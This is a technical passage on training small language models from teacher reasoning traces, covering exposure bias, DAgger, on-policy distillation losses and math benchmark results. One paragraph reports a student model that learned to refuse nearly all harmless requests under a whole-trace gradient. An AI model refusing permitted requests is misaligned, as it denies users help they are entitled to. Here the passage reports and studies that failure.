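The style of the reasoning also matters. Models often react to a planted error with a phrase such as "Wait", and about 15% of the sentences in ordinary traces express doubt. When another model reworded the reasoning so far, the new version happened to contain fewer such phrases. The original models continued in the same confident tone, expressing doubt in about 8% of sentences, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit.

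Models may reach the right answer more easily after a planted error than after one of their own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, placed an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the reasoning on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. DeepSeek students of 8 to 32 billion parameters left the mistake uncorrected in their reasoning and still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of the MATH-500 cases. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the mistake openly, doing so in 81.9% of the MATH-500 cases.

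Without planted mistakes, such rescues almost disappeared. The 8-billion-parameter student reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. It still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all problems. On MATH-500 it rescued none of its wrong conclusions. This is probably a selection effect. A model can easily spot an error it would never make, such as 3 + 4 = 6, but its own errors survive to the end of the reasoning because it has failed to spot them. These figures exclude errors the model corrected along the way, so they do not measure its overall recovery rate.

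Students recover much less well from a whole wrong solution. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student produce solutions with wrong final answers. They then placed one at the start of a larger student's reasoning and let it continue. They tested students of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of problems, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Accuracy fell steeply, and adding an instruction to think again brought it back to at most about half its normal level.

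These prefixes come closest to a real derailed trace, because a small distilled model wrote them. They are also an extreme case, since each contains a finished solution with a stated answer and so does little to prompt the model to keep working. Together with the results of von Recum and colleagues, they suggest that a student can recover from one wrong step much more easily than from a long stretch of wrong reasoning. An error cascade depends on this difficulty in recovering, but these results do not show how often students write such stretches.

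Models with high benchmark scores do not necessarily recover well. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted 15 models with part of each model's own reasoning about a different problem. On problems that every model normally solved eight times out of eight, accuracy fell to 74.9% on average. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models on the benchmarks, recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest, recovered only 33.4% of the time. Two distilled students with 1.5 billion parameters each, from different teachers and training sets, recovered 60.6% and 95.2% of the time, so size alone evidently does not determine r.

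*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) showed that language models of the time could recover from corrupted prefixes, and that the loss of quality did not grow with prefix length. It concluded that exposure bias might be overestimated. But the models wrote general text, whose correctness doesn't depend on any single line, so the result is weak evidence about a 20,000-token proof or calculation.

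### Students that cannot follow the teacher at all

A small student may fail on a long trace because the reasoning is too hard for it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students of many sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 problems. One version of the training set had long, reflective traces from a reasoning model, and the other had short solutions from an ordinary model of similar size. The table shows the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

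| Student | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that small models lack the capacity to learn from long traces, but some of the deficit they measured may come from looping or cut-off answers. They tested at temperature zero with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and Pipis and colleagues found that at low temperature DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 76% of its AIME answers. Size also doesn't fully explain the deficit, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller one than the general model of the same size.

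Li and Goyal tested capacity more directly. For each model, they picked problems that it solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. With this help, each model still solved only 19.7% to 35.0% of its own hard problems, and no model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were hard for all of them. Text from a student's own distillation teacher, the kind it had trained on, helped no more than text from other strong models.

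On the hardest problems, students that started from a good, familiar prefix still could not finish, which is hard to reconcile with exposure bias as the main cause of failure. The test does not rule out exposure bias, because the student has to write the rest of the trace itself and can go off course there.

### Four explanations for one failed trace

Suppose a student gets a problem wrong, and its trace contains the dropped sign from the earlier example, 2x + 6 = −4 instead of −2x + 6 = −4. That error could have come about in several ways.

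- **Exposure bias.** The student handles the sign correctly after the teacher's tidy lines but not after its own messier ones. Or it drops the sign once and then makes new errors that it would not have made after a correct line.
- **Limited capacity.** The student has not reliably learned to expand a bracket with a minus sign, so it drops the sign after any prefix.
- **Noisy teacher data.** Some of the teacher's traces contain the same slip, and the student has learned it.
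- **Length limits.** The student noticed that x = −5 fails when substituted back, and was repairing the mistake when it ran out of tokens.

Different experiments would pick out each of them.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | Compare the student's next step after its own correct prefix and after a teacher's prefix that has reached the same point | More errors after its own prefix |
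| Limited capacity | Train a larger student on the same traces | Far fewer errors after both kinds of prefix |
| Noisy teacher data | Retrain the same student on cleaned traces | The particular fault becomes rarer |
| Length limits | Continue the cut-off answers with a larger token budget | Many end in the right answer |

The length check is the cheapest and should come first, because a cut-off answer is otherwise indistinguishable from a wrong one in the score.

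Teacher data can be noisy even when every final answer is right. Yan and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss-120b tends to repeat itself, particularly at low temperature. They filtered out the repetitive traces because training on them can make a student repeat itself endlessly. Li and Goyal found in controlled training runs that students inherit a teacher's weakness at recovering from distractions even if they train only on the teacher's correct traces. Retraining on cleaned traces would have to remove habits like these as well as wrong steps.

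Capacity also depends on more than parameter count. In one of Pipis and colleagues' experiments, training failed to teach small networks the first step through a simple graph, although they were large enough to represent the solution. A larger student might avoid this failure, but so might the same student trained on better-chosen traces. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation through Error-Aware Self-Reflection*, rewrote the teacher's traces to account for the student's own errors and gained more than 2% over other methods. The rewritten traces both suit the student and show it its own mistakes, so the gain could support either the capacity explanation or exposure bias.

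The main difficulty in testing for exposure bias is choosing a fair comparison. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a verified correct trace, samples four continuations and counts how many succeed. If the student succeeds only after a long prefix, it can do the final steps but not the earlier ones. However, a longer prefix also gives away more of the solution, so success after it does not show that the student's own text was the problem. A fair comparison needs two prefixes that have made equal progress and differ only in who wrote them. Von Recum and colleagues came close to this with their swap experiment and found almost no difference for the smallest student, but only on problems that every model could solve.

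To detect a cascade, someone also has to find the first wrong line in a student's trace, make a copy with only that line corrected, and have the student continue many times from each version. If the student makes more new errors after the wrong line than after the corrected one, the early error has set off a cascade. Comparing only the final answers would not show this, because the wrong line can make an answer wrong without any further error.

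## How does on-policy correction work, step by step?

On-policy correction trains the student on text it generates itself, with the teacher supplying the target for each next step. The idea is older than language models, and its original form, DAgger, is the simplest to follow.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in the same 2011 paper as the recoverability bound. In its simplest form it works like this:

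1. Record the expert performing the task and train a first learner on the recording. Up to this point it is ordinary behavior cloning.
2. Let the learner perform the task alone and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new learner on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

The expert's answers in step 3 only become training data and do not change what the learner did. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game with a human expert. When the learner drifts towards the edge of the track, its view of the road from there goes into the dataset with the expert's steering for that view. A good driver's own laps would contain few such views.

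The dataset keeps growing because each new learner encounters somewhat different situations and should still handle the old ones. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the learners satisfies the uLε bound from the theory section, up to a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single learner on the situations from all rounds. The guarantee is therefore weak if no learner of the chosen size can copy the expert in those situations.

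### From DAgger to distillation

A language model is a more informative expert than a human driver because it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, rather than only naming the next one. Two papers from June 2023 used these probabilities to train student models on text the students had generated.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, introduced generalized knowledge distillation, which has two main settings. The first is the fraction of training text that the student writes, from 0, where all the text comes from a fixed dataset, to 1, where the student writes all of it. The second is the measure of the gap between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities, which can be the forward KL, the reverse KL or a blend. They tested the method on summarisation, translation and grade-school arithmetic, using students of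 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. All the students had already been fine-tuned with supervision, because the method assumes they can write text good enough for the teacher to give feedback on.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used techniques from reinforcement learning to minimise the reverse KL between whole responses. The models had between 120 million and 13 billion parameters and learned to follow written instructions.

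Today's on-policy distillation (OPD) combines parts of both. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a problem. It does not need a reference solution or even a known answer.
2. Let the student write a rollout, and store the probability it gave to each token.
3. Run the teacher over the problem and the rollout once. Since the text already exists, a single pass gives the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position.
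4. Compute the loss at each token from the two models' probabilities.
5. Update the student and start again with a new rollout.

Unlike DAgger, this loop normally discards old rollouts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a rollout becomes stale as the student changes. Running the teacher over it again updates the scores, but the prefixes still come from an older student.

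The loop resembles reinforcement learning closely enough that developers can reuse the same software. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a one-line change to code that already keeps a model close to a reference model, in which the developer replaces the reference model with the teacher. The rollout does not have to reach an answer, because the teacher can score each token as soon as the student writes it.

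In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used DAgger to train models to fix software bugs over many turns. At each turn, the teacher writes out what it would do next, and the student trains on that text with the ordinary SFT loss. Because the method needs only the teacher's text, the teacher can also be a commercial model whose probabilities are not available.

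### The loss in three forms

The usual starting point for OPD is the reverse KL between whole traces:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σ_y S(y | x) × [log S(y | x) − log T(y | x)]

By the product rule, the difference in brackets is a sum of differences for single tokens. Averaging each of them over the student's choice at that position gives a next-token reverse KL, so the whole expression equals

Σₜ E_S [ KL( S(· | hₜ) ‖ T(· | hₜ) ) ]

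The sum for SFT in the first section averaged over the teacher's prefixes instead, and used the forward KL.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to compute the next-token term. The full-vocabulary form sums over every token the model could write next, often more than 100,000, and needs a lot of memory. The top-k form keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales each model's probabilities over them to sum to 1. The sampled-token form uses only the token the student wrote, and its loss is log S(yₜ | hₜ) − log T(yₜ | hₜ).

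The top-k tokens can come from the student's ranking or the teacher's. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, used the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and found that training collapsed without the rescaling. The top-k form is an approximation because it ignores all other tokens, but those tokens may hold very little of the probability. In the successful runs of Li, Zuo and colleagues, the tokens in both models' top k held 97% to 99% of the probability.

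All three forms assume that the student and the teacher tokenize text in the same way. Fu and colleagues give the example of a marker that opens the model's reasoning, which the two models may split into different tokens. The teacher then gives a low probability to the student's first token, so the loss penalises text that the teacher itself would be likely to generate.

### One position worked by hand

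In the equation from the first section, 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1, the student has subtracted 5 from both sides and is about to expand the bracket. For simplicity, suppose that "−2x" and "2x" are single tokens, and that only one other token is possible. The last column shows the score, ln(T/S), which is the negative of the sampled-token loss.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "−2x", the correct step | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
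| "2x", the slip | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.79 |
| Another token | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The full-vocabulary reverse KL weights by the student's probabilities:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.36

The forward KL weights by the teacher's:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.24

Most of the reverse KL comes from the slip, which the student writes far too often, while most of the forward KL comes from the correct step, which it writes too rarely. With k = 2, the top-k form keeps only these two steps and gives a reverse KL of about 0.38.

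In the sampled-token form, the score depends on which token the student samples. It is ln(0.05/0.3) = −1.79 for the slip and +0.41 for the correct step. Over many rollouts that reach this position, the student samples the three tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the average score is 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.3 × 1.79 − 0.1 × 0.69 ≈ −0.36, which is the negative of the reverse KL. The sampled-token form is unbiased because the student samples tokens with the same probabilities that the reverse KL uses as weights.

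To update the student, the software treats the score r as a fixed number and minimises −r × log S(yₜ | hₜ). A positive score makes the drawn token more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. On average, the update is the same as for the full reverse KL. Differentiating log S − log T for the drawn token would not work, because log T is a constant and the gradient of log S averages to zero over the student's own draws.

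A single update can still be quite different from one loss to another. The table shows how strongly each loss would push the student's logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) if training could adjust them directly.

| Next token | Full reverse KL | Full forward KL | Sampled token, slip drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "−2x" | +0.46 | +0.30 | +1.08 |
| "2x" | −0.43 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
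| Another token | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.18 |

When the student draws the slip, the sampled-token update also pushes up the third token, although the teacher gives that token less probability than the student does. As Song and Zheng explain, a negative score shows that a token was a poor choice but not which token would have been better. The update therefore spreads the upward push over the other tokens in proportion to the student's existing probabilities. Further draws correct the mistake on average, but training is noisier.

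### After the slip

Suppose the student draws "2x" and completes the line as 2x + 6 = −4. The teacher would probably also write "+ 6 = −4" after "2x", so these tokens add little to the loss. At the start of the next line, the student can continue by subtracting 6, or stop and check with a word like "Wait". Suppose the two models give these options the following probabilities.

| Next token | Student | Teacher |
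|---|---|---|
| "Subtract" | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Another token | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reverse KL here is about 0.73, twice its value at the slip. The update makes the student less likely to carry on and more likely to check. SFT never computes a loss at this point, because the teacher's trace does not contain the slip. In the two-state model from the theory section, the loss at the slip can lower the error rate e, and the loss after the slip can raise the repair rate r.

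The loss can teach the student to check its work only if the teacher would check at the same point. If the teacher also gave 0.90 to "Subtract" and 0.05 to "Wait", the loss there would be zero. The loss is also small at the wrong final answer, because almost any competent model, including the teacher, would write x = −5 after 2x = −10.

Thinking Machines Lab shows this in a real rollout. A trick question asks how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that solves the problem, gave the largest penalties to tokens that opened the misleading phrases and did not penalise the wrong final answer. The penalties usefully mark where the reasoning went wrong, but the loss does not measure whether the answer is correct. A repetition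 loop can also escape penalty. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher kept assigning high probability to the student's text as it repeated itself, because the next repetition is easy to predict.

### Covering the teacher's options or committing to one

Forward and reverse KL would both be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly, but they rank imperfect students differently. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to begin the equation by subtracting 5 or by expanding the bracket, and gives only 1% probability to the classic mistake of taking 5 − 2 first and writing 3(x − 3) = 1. Two students that cannot match these probabilities illustrate the difference.

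| | Subtract 5 | Expand | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that spreads out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Student that commits | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that keeps both good openings, even though that student makes the mistake 40% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the student that has nearly dropped one good opening but rarely makes the mistake. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of outputs that the teacher often produces. This is why Gu and colleagues chose reverse KL for students much smaller than their teachers. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that outputs became less diverse as they moved from forward to reverse KL, and that the best choice depended on the task.

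The choice of prefixes is separate from the choice of divergence, although papers often pair off-policy training with forward KL and on-policy training with reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used forward KL on student-written prefixes in several of their main experiments.

In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) study those two pairings when a student learns from several teachers, and show a weakness of reverse KL. The best student under forward KL averages the teachers' probabilities, while the best student under reverse KL takes their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one teacher gives the correct one a probability of 90% while another gives it 0.01%. The student gives it about 45% under forward KL but only about 3% under reverse KL, so one badly mistaken teacher can nearly rule out a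 correct answer.

The direction of the KL also affects how fast a student learns, which the mode-seeking picture does not show. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, analysed the push on each token's logit. With forward KL, the push is the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. With reverse KL, the push is scaled by the student's probability, so a token that the student almost never writes barely moves. In the example after the slip, forward KL pushes "Wait" up by 0.55 and reverse KL by only 0.16. This matters for recovery because a student that rarely checks its work gives little probability to the words that begin a check.

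Strauss and colleagues prove that under forward KL, the time needed to learn an unlikely token grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the token's starting probability. Under reverse KL, it grows at least roughly as a power of 1/p. The proof assumes the logits can be adjusted directly, but an experiment with real models gave consistent results. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to use programming functions released after the student itself. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student quickly learned to name the right function as often as the teacher did. Reverse KL alone was much slower. On tasks the student could already do to some extent, reverse KL did at least as well as forward KL.

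### A score for every token

Reinforcement learning on final answers also trains the student on its own text, but it gets much less information from each rollout. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives the whole trace a single score. In the example, the trace ending in x = −5 gets a bad score, which counts equally against the dropped sign and the correct subtraction and division that follow it. Training needs many attempts to separate the harmful token from the harmless ones. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which move lost the game; OPD is like having a coach who grades every move.

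The methods differ in the source of the prefix, the source of the token to train on, and the weight given to that token. The table follows a comparison by Li, Qiang and colleagues.

| Method | Prefix from | Token from | Weight on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher traces | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| DAgger | Mostly the student in later rounds | Teacher | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | How much better the outcome was than expected |
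| OPD, sampled token | Student | Student | ln(T/S) |

*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) emphasises that the on-policy distillation (OPD) score measures the teacher's preference, not correctness. A harmless change of wording can lower the student's score, and a correct method that the teacher rarely uses can lower it even more. A student that fully optimised this objective would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning does not limit the student to the teacher's level.

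Liu and colleagues also question whether OPD needs a score for every token. Across nine pairs of Qwen3 models, they trained on only one or two tokens per rollout, about 0.05% of the text. With the tokens that had the most extreme scores, the student usually did at least as well as with full supervision. Even one random token per rollout clearly improved the student, because random tokens from many rollouts push in roughly the same direction as all the tokens together, but with more noise.

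The results with extreme tokens are harder to explain as simple imitation, because some of the best students in those experiments ended up further from the teacher in reverse KL. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, likewise found that training works as long as it moves the few tokens with the largest disagreements towards the teacher, even if it moves other tokens away. Both findings suggest that most of the benefit comes from a few positions, such as the dropped sign. They also suggest that KL divergence is useful mainly for finding those positions and does not itself have to fall.

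### What the usual gradient leaves out

The student's parameters affect the OPD loss by setting the next-token probabilities at each prefix and by determining which prefixes the student writes. The usual gradient includes only the first effect. It treats the rollout as fixed text and adjusts the probabilities along it. Agarwal and colleagues made this choice because it keeps training stable and requires little computation. As a result, the slip in the example gets its own score of −1.79 but no extra penalty for the disagreement of 0.73 on the next line.

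The exact gradient of the whole-trace reverse KL includes the second effect. Each token's score also includes the scores of all later tokens, so a token is penalized if it leads to low-scoring ones. MiniLLM uses this gradient, but Gu and colleagues found that it rewarded very short responses, including empty ones, because every extra token is another chance to diverge from the teacher. Small students also earned high scores by repeating phrases. To fix these problems, they averaged the later scores over the remaining length and sampled each token from a mixture weighted 20% toward the teacher and 80% toward the student.

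Long traces make the exact, whole-trace gradient noisier. When tokens are sampled, Fu and colleagues' worst-case bound on the variance grows with the square of the trace length L for the usual gradient and with the fourth power for the whole-trace gradient. These are upper bounds, and real training may be far from them. But in a toy task where a point had to move along a line to a target, training with the whole-trace gradient was much noisier and often settled in the wrong place, while training with the usual gradient reached the target. Thinking Machines Lab also tried including later scores and found no improvement.

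The whole-trace gradient is noisy, and Strauss and colleagues show that it also favours tokens after which the student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher gives those tokens low probability. They call this future agreement bias. For each possible next token, let G be the reverse KL between the two models over everything that would follow it. The whole-trace gradient then equals a next-token gradient towards an altered teacher, whose probabilities are the original teacher's multiplied by e^(−G) and rescaled.

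Suppose the student and teacher in the example differ by 0.001 per token on every path. After the correct step or the third token, the student has 4,000 tokens left to write, so G is 4. After the slip, it reaches a wrong answer in 500 tokens, so G is 0.5. The correct step's weight falls from 0.9 to about 0.016, while the slip's weight falls only from 0.05 to about 0.030. After rescaling, the altered teacher gives the slip a probability of 64% and the correct step 35%.

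Strauss and colleagues observed this bias when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. The student trained with the whole-trace gradient came to refuse almost all the harmless requests. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions for how to finish one are similar, whereas their predictions for a helpful answer can differ much more. Students trained with the usual gradient moved towards the teacher's refusal rates.

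The bias can also help. If a problem has several correct approaches and the student already continues one of them much as the teacher would, the whole-trace gradient can quickly move the student to that approach. The usual gradient moves the student toward the approach the teacher is most likely to use, which may be harder for the student to learn.

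## When does on-policy correction raise math scores, and when does it fail?

On-policy distillation (OPD) owes much of its popularity to one comparison in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from Alibaba. The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter student already trained with off-policy distillation. They then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with OPD from a stronger teacher, using only math and code problems for both. The table shows pass@1, with pass@64 in brackets.

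| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours for the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | – |
| Reinforcement learning added | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 17,920 |
| OPD added | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 1,800 |

On AIME 2024, OPD gained 19.4 points and reinforcement learning gained 12.6, and OPD used about a fifteenth as much computing time per point gained. The gap between the two copies is only two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025, but OPD also scored higher on MATH-500 and on coding and science tests, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

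Both copies trained on their own rollouts, so we can learn little about exposure bias by comparing them. OPD's lead over reinforcement learning must come from its more detailed feedback, not from practice on self-written prefixes. Measuring the value of those prefixes would require training another copy on more teacher-written traces for the same computing time.

Thinking Machines Lab came closer to that comparison in October 2025, when it tried to reproduce the Qwen result. It first fine-tuned the base 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions to 400,000 problems, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. OPD then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 problems with four rollouts each. The lab extrapolated from the first stage's learning curve and estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million problems to reach 70%. By that estimate, OPD used about a ninth of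 the computation SFT would need, or a thirtieth if the computation for generating the teacher's solutions is included.

The estimate is an extrapolation, and the ten-point gain amounts to three problems. QwQ-32B wrote the solutions for SFT, but the lab used Qwen3-8B to score the rollouts because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model, so a teacher of the student's own size was enough. The lab also notes that DeepSeek had already brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 86% on the same test through off-policy distillation. SFT on enough good traces can therefore score higher, and OPD's advantage in this case is that it is cheaper.

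### Teachers from the student's own family

Several large developers have since adopted OPD, mostly to combine skills. Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists from its model MiMo-V2-Flash, then distilled them into one student, with each specialist scoring the student's rollouts in its subject. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student's score rose from 89.3% to 94.1% on AIME 2025, where the best teacher scored 93.9%, and from 76.9% to 84.4% on the February 2025 HMMT set, where the best teacher scored 82.6%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student scored 45.4%, below its best teacher's 51.7%. Xiaomi credits the method with avoiding exposure bias, but by default its training also includes a reward based on the final outcome, so the teachers' feedback may not account for the whole gain.

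Z.ai uses OPD as the last stage of training for GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that training on one goal after another had eroded skills from earlier stages, and that the developers recovered them by using the model's own checkpoints from those stages as teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports distilling more than ten specialised teachers into one student, using the full-vocabulary loss because it gives steadier gradients.

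Xiaomi's and Z.ai's teachers are mostly offshoots of the student. Experiments with small models suggest that this kinship matters a great deal.

### One student, two teachers

Li, Zuo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with two different teachers, keeping the problems and settings the same. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is that same student after further reinforcement learning. The other, R1-Distill-7B, is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. They measured success by how much of the gap to the teacher the student closed:

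(score after OPD − score before) / (teacher's score − score before)

If OPD raises a student's score from 30% to 46% and its teacher scores 50%, the student has closed 80% of the gap. The student closed more than 80% of the gap with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher but gained nothing with R1-Distill-7B. The table includes this result and the same group's other experiments within the DeepSeek family.

| Student | Teacher | What the teacher is | Result |
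|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | The student after reinforcement learning | Over 80% of the gap closed |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | A larger model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | No gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | R1-Distill-7B after reinforcement learning | Large gain |
| R1-Distill-7B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | The student after reinforcement learning | Gain |
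| R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-14B | A larger model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces | Little change |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | The student before reinforcement learning | Falls back to its earlier level |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | A larger model, slightly stronger than the student | Falls back to the same level |

The last two rows are the most surprising. When JustRL-1.5B was trained with its own earlier checkpoint as the teacher, it lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. Its score fell by nearly the same amount with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though R1-Distill-7B outscores it. OPD moves a student towards the teacher's way of writing, whether or not that helps the student.

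Model size does not explain the failures, since JustRL-1.5B nearly matches R1-Distill-7B. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can therefore reach that level of skill, but the smaller model could not reach it by imitating the larger one.

Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that OPD needs a teacher that reasons in a style compatible with the student's and knows something the student's earlier training did not cover. The second condition fits the table well. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B in the same way, and when the larger one was the teacher, the loss started out small, so there was little to correct. It is less clear whether this pair meets the first condition. Li, Zuo and colleagues infer from the reversed experiments that the two models reason alike, but elsewhere suggest that R1-Distill-7B failed because its style suits the student less well than that of JustRL-1.5B.

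The Qwen models provide evidence for the style condition. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned more from a 4-billion-parameter base model that had gone through reinforcement learning than from the released Qwen3-4B, even though Qwen3-4B itself scored slightly higher. Prompt wording also affected the results: when the training problems used the same instructions that JustRL-1.5B was trained with, the student closed about 85% of the gap instead of about 80%.

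### Measuring agreement between teacher and student

Li, Zuo and colleagues track compatibility with the overlap ratio. This is the share of the student's 16 most probable tokens that are also among the teacher's top 16, averaged over the positions in the student's rollout. The ratio rose from about 72% to above 91% in successful runs and stagnated in failing ones.

The overlap ratio is almost certain to rise when OPD works, because the loss rewards the student for matching the teacher. The ratio would be more useful if it could predict success before training starts. It did for the two Qwen teachers, where the better one began with higher overlap, and the accuracy gap remained even after the overlaps converged. In another experiment, however, students did better on problems from the teacher's own training set even though their overlap was lower throughout. The tokens they shared with the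 teacher had more of the probability, so counting shared tokens alone can mislead.

The group also tested which tokens matter most for learning. Training on only the shared tokens worked as well as training on all of the student's top 16, while training on only the unshared ones did much worse. OPD therefore mostly adjusts the balance among tokens to which both models already assign high probability. This limits what it can teach a student that still assigns low probability to the teacher's preferred next step.

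### Supervised training first

SFT can make those steps likely. Li, Zuo and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write solutions to 200,000 problems and fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter base model on the usable ones. They then ran OPD with the same teacher on about 30,000 other problems. A second copy of the base model skipped SFT and went straight to OPD on those 30,000. The copy that had SFT first started OPD with higher overlap, trained more smoothly and finished with higher accuracy.

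Since the first copy was also trained on up to 200,000 extra solutions, part of its advantage may come from more training. Still, the result fits the practice of the Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab, who both ran off-policy distillation before OPD. Exposure bias is usually given as a reason to replace teacher-written prefixes with student-written ones, but here training on student-written prefixes worked well only after training on teacher-written ones.

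### OPD against reinforcement learning

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared OPD with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The student was again the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and the teachers were the released 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models after further GRPO training. The table shows scores on three of the seven mathematics tests and the average over all seven.

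| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| GRPO | 63.1 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 22.4 |
| OPD, 1.7-billion teacher | 75.6 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 28.1 |
| OPD, 4-billion teacher | 74.4 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 26.7 |

OPD beat GRPO with either teacher, using one rollout per problem to GRPO's eight. The student still scored far below its teachers, which averaged 50.2 and 65.4. All the models answered with Qwen3's long reasoning phase switched off, so the scores measure how well OPD teaches concise solutions and are weaker evidence about traces of 20,000 tokens.

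Reinforcement learning may catch up with OPD in longer runs. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that students' scores rose quickly under OPD, then levelled off or even fell, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. Scores rose more slowly under reinforcement learning, but for longer. The paper's method uses the teacher only to decide which tokens in successful rollouts get most of the credit. It beat OPD by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, with the largest margin for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student.

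### Finding solutions the student can already reach

Wang, Wang and colleagues also asked whether OPD gives a student new abilities. They let each model try every problem up to 1,024 times and compared pass@k as k grew. The students trained with OPD clearly led up to about 64 attempts, but the base model caught up with more attempts. They conclude that OPD steers the student towards reasoning it could already produce occasionally, much as reinforcement learning does.

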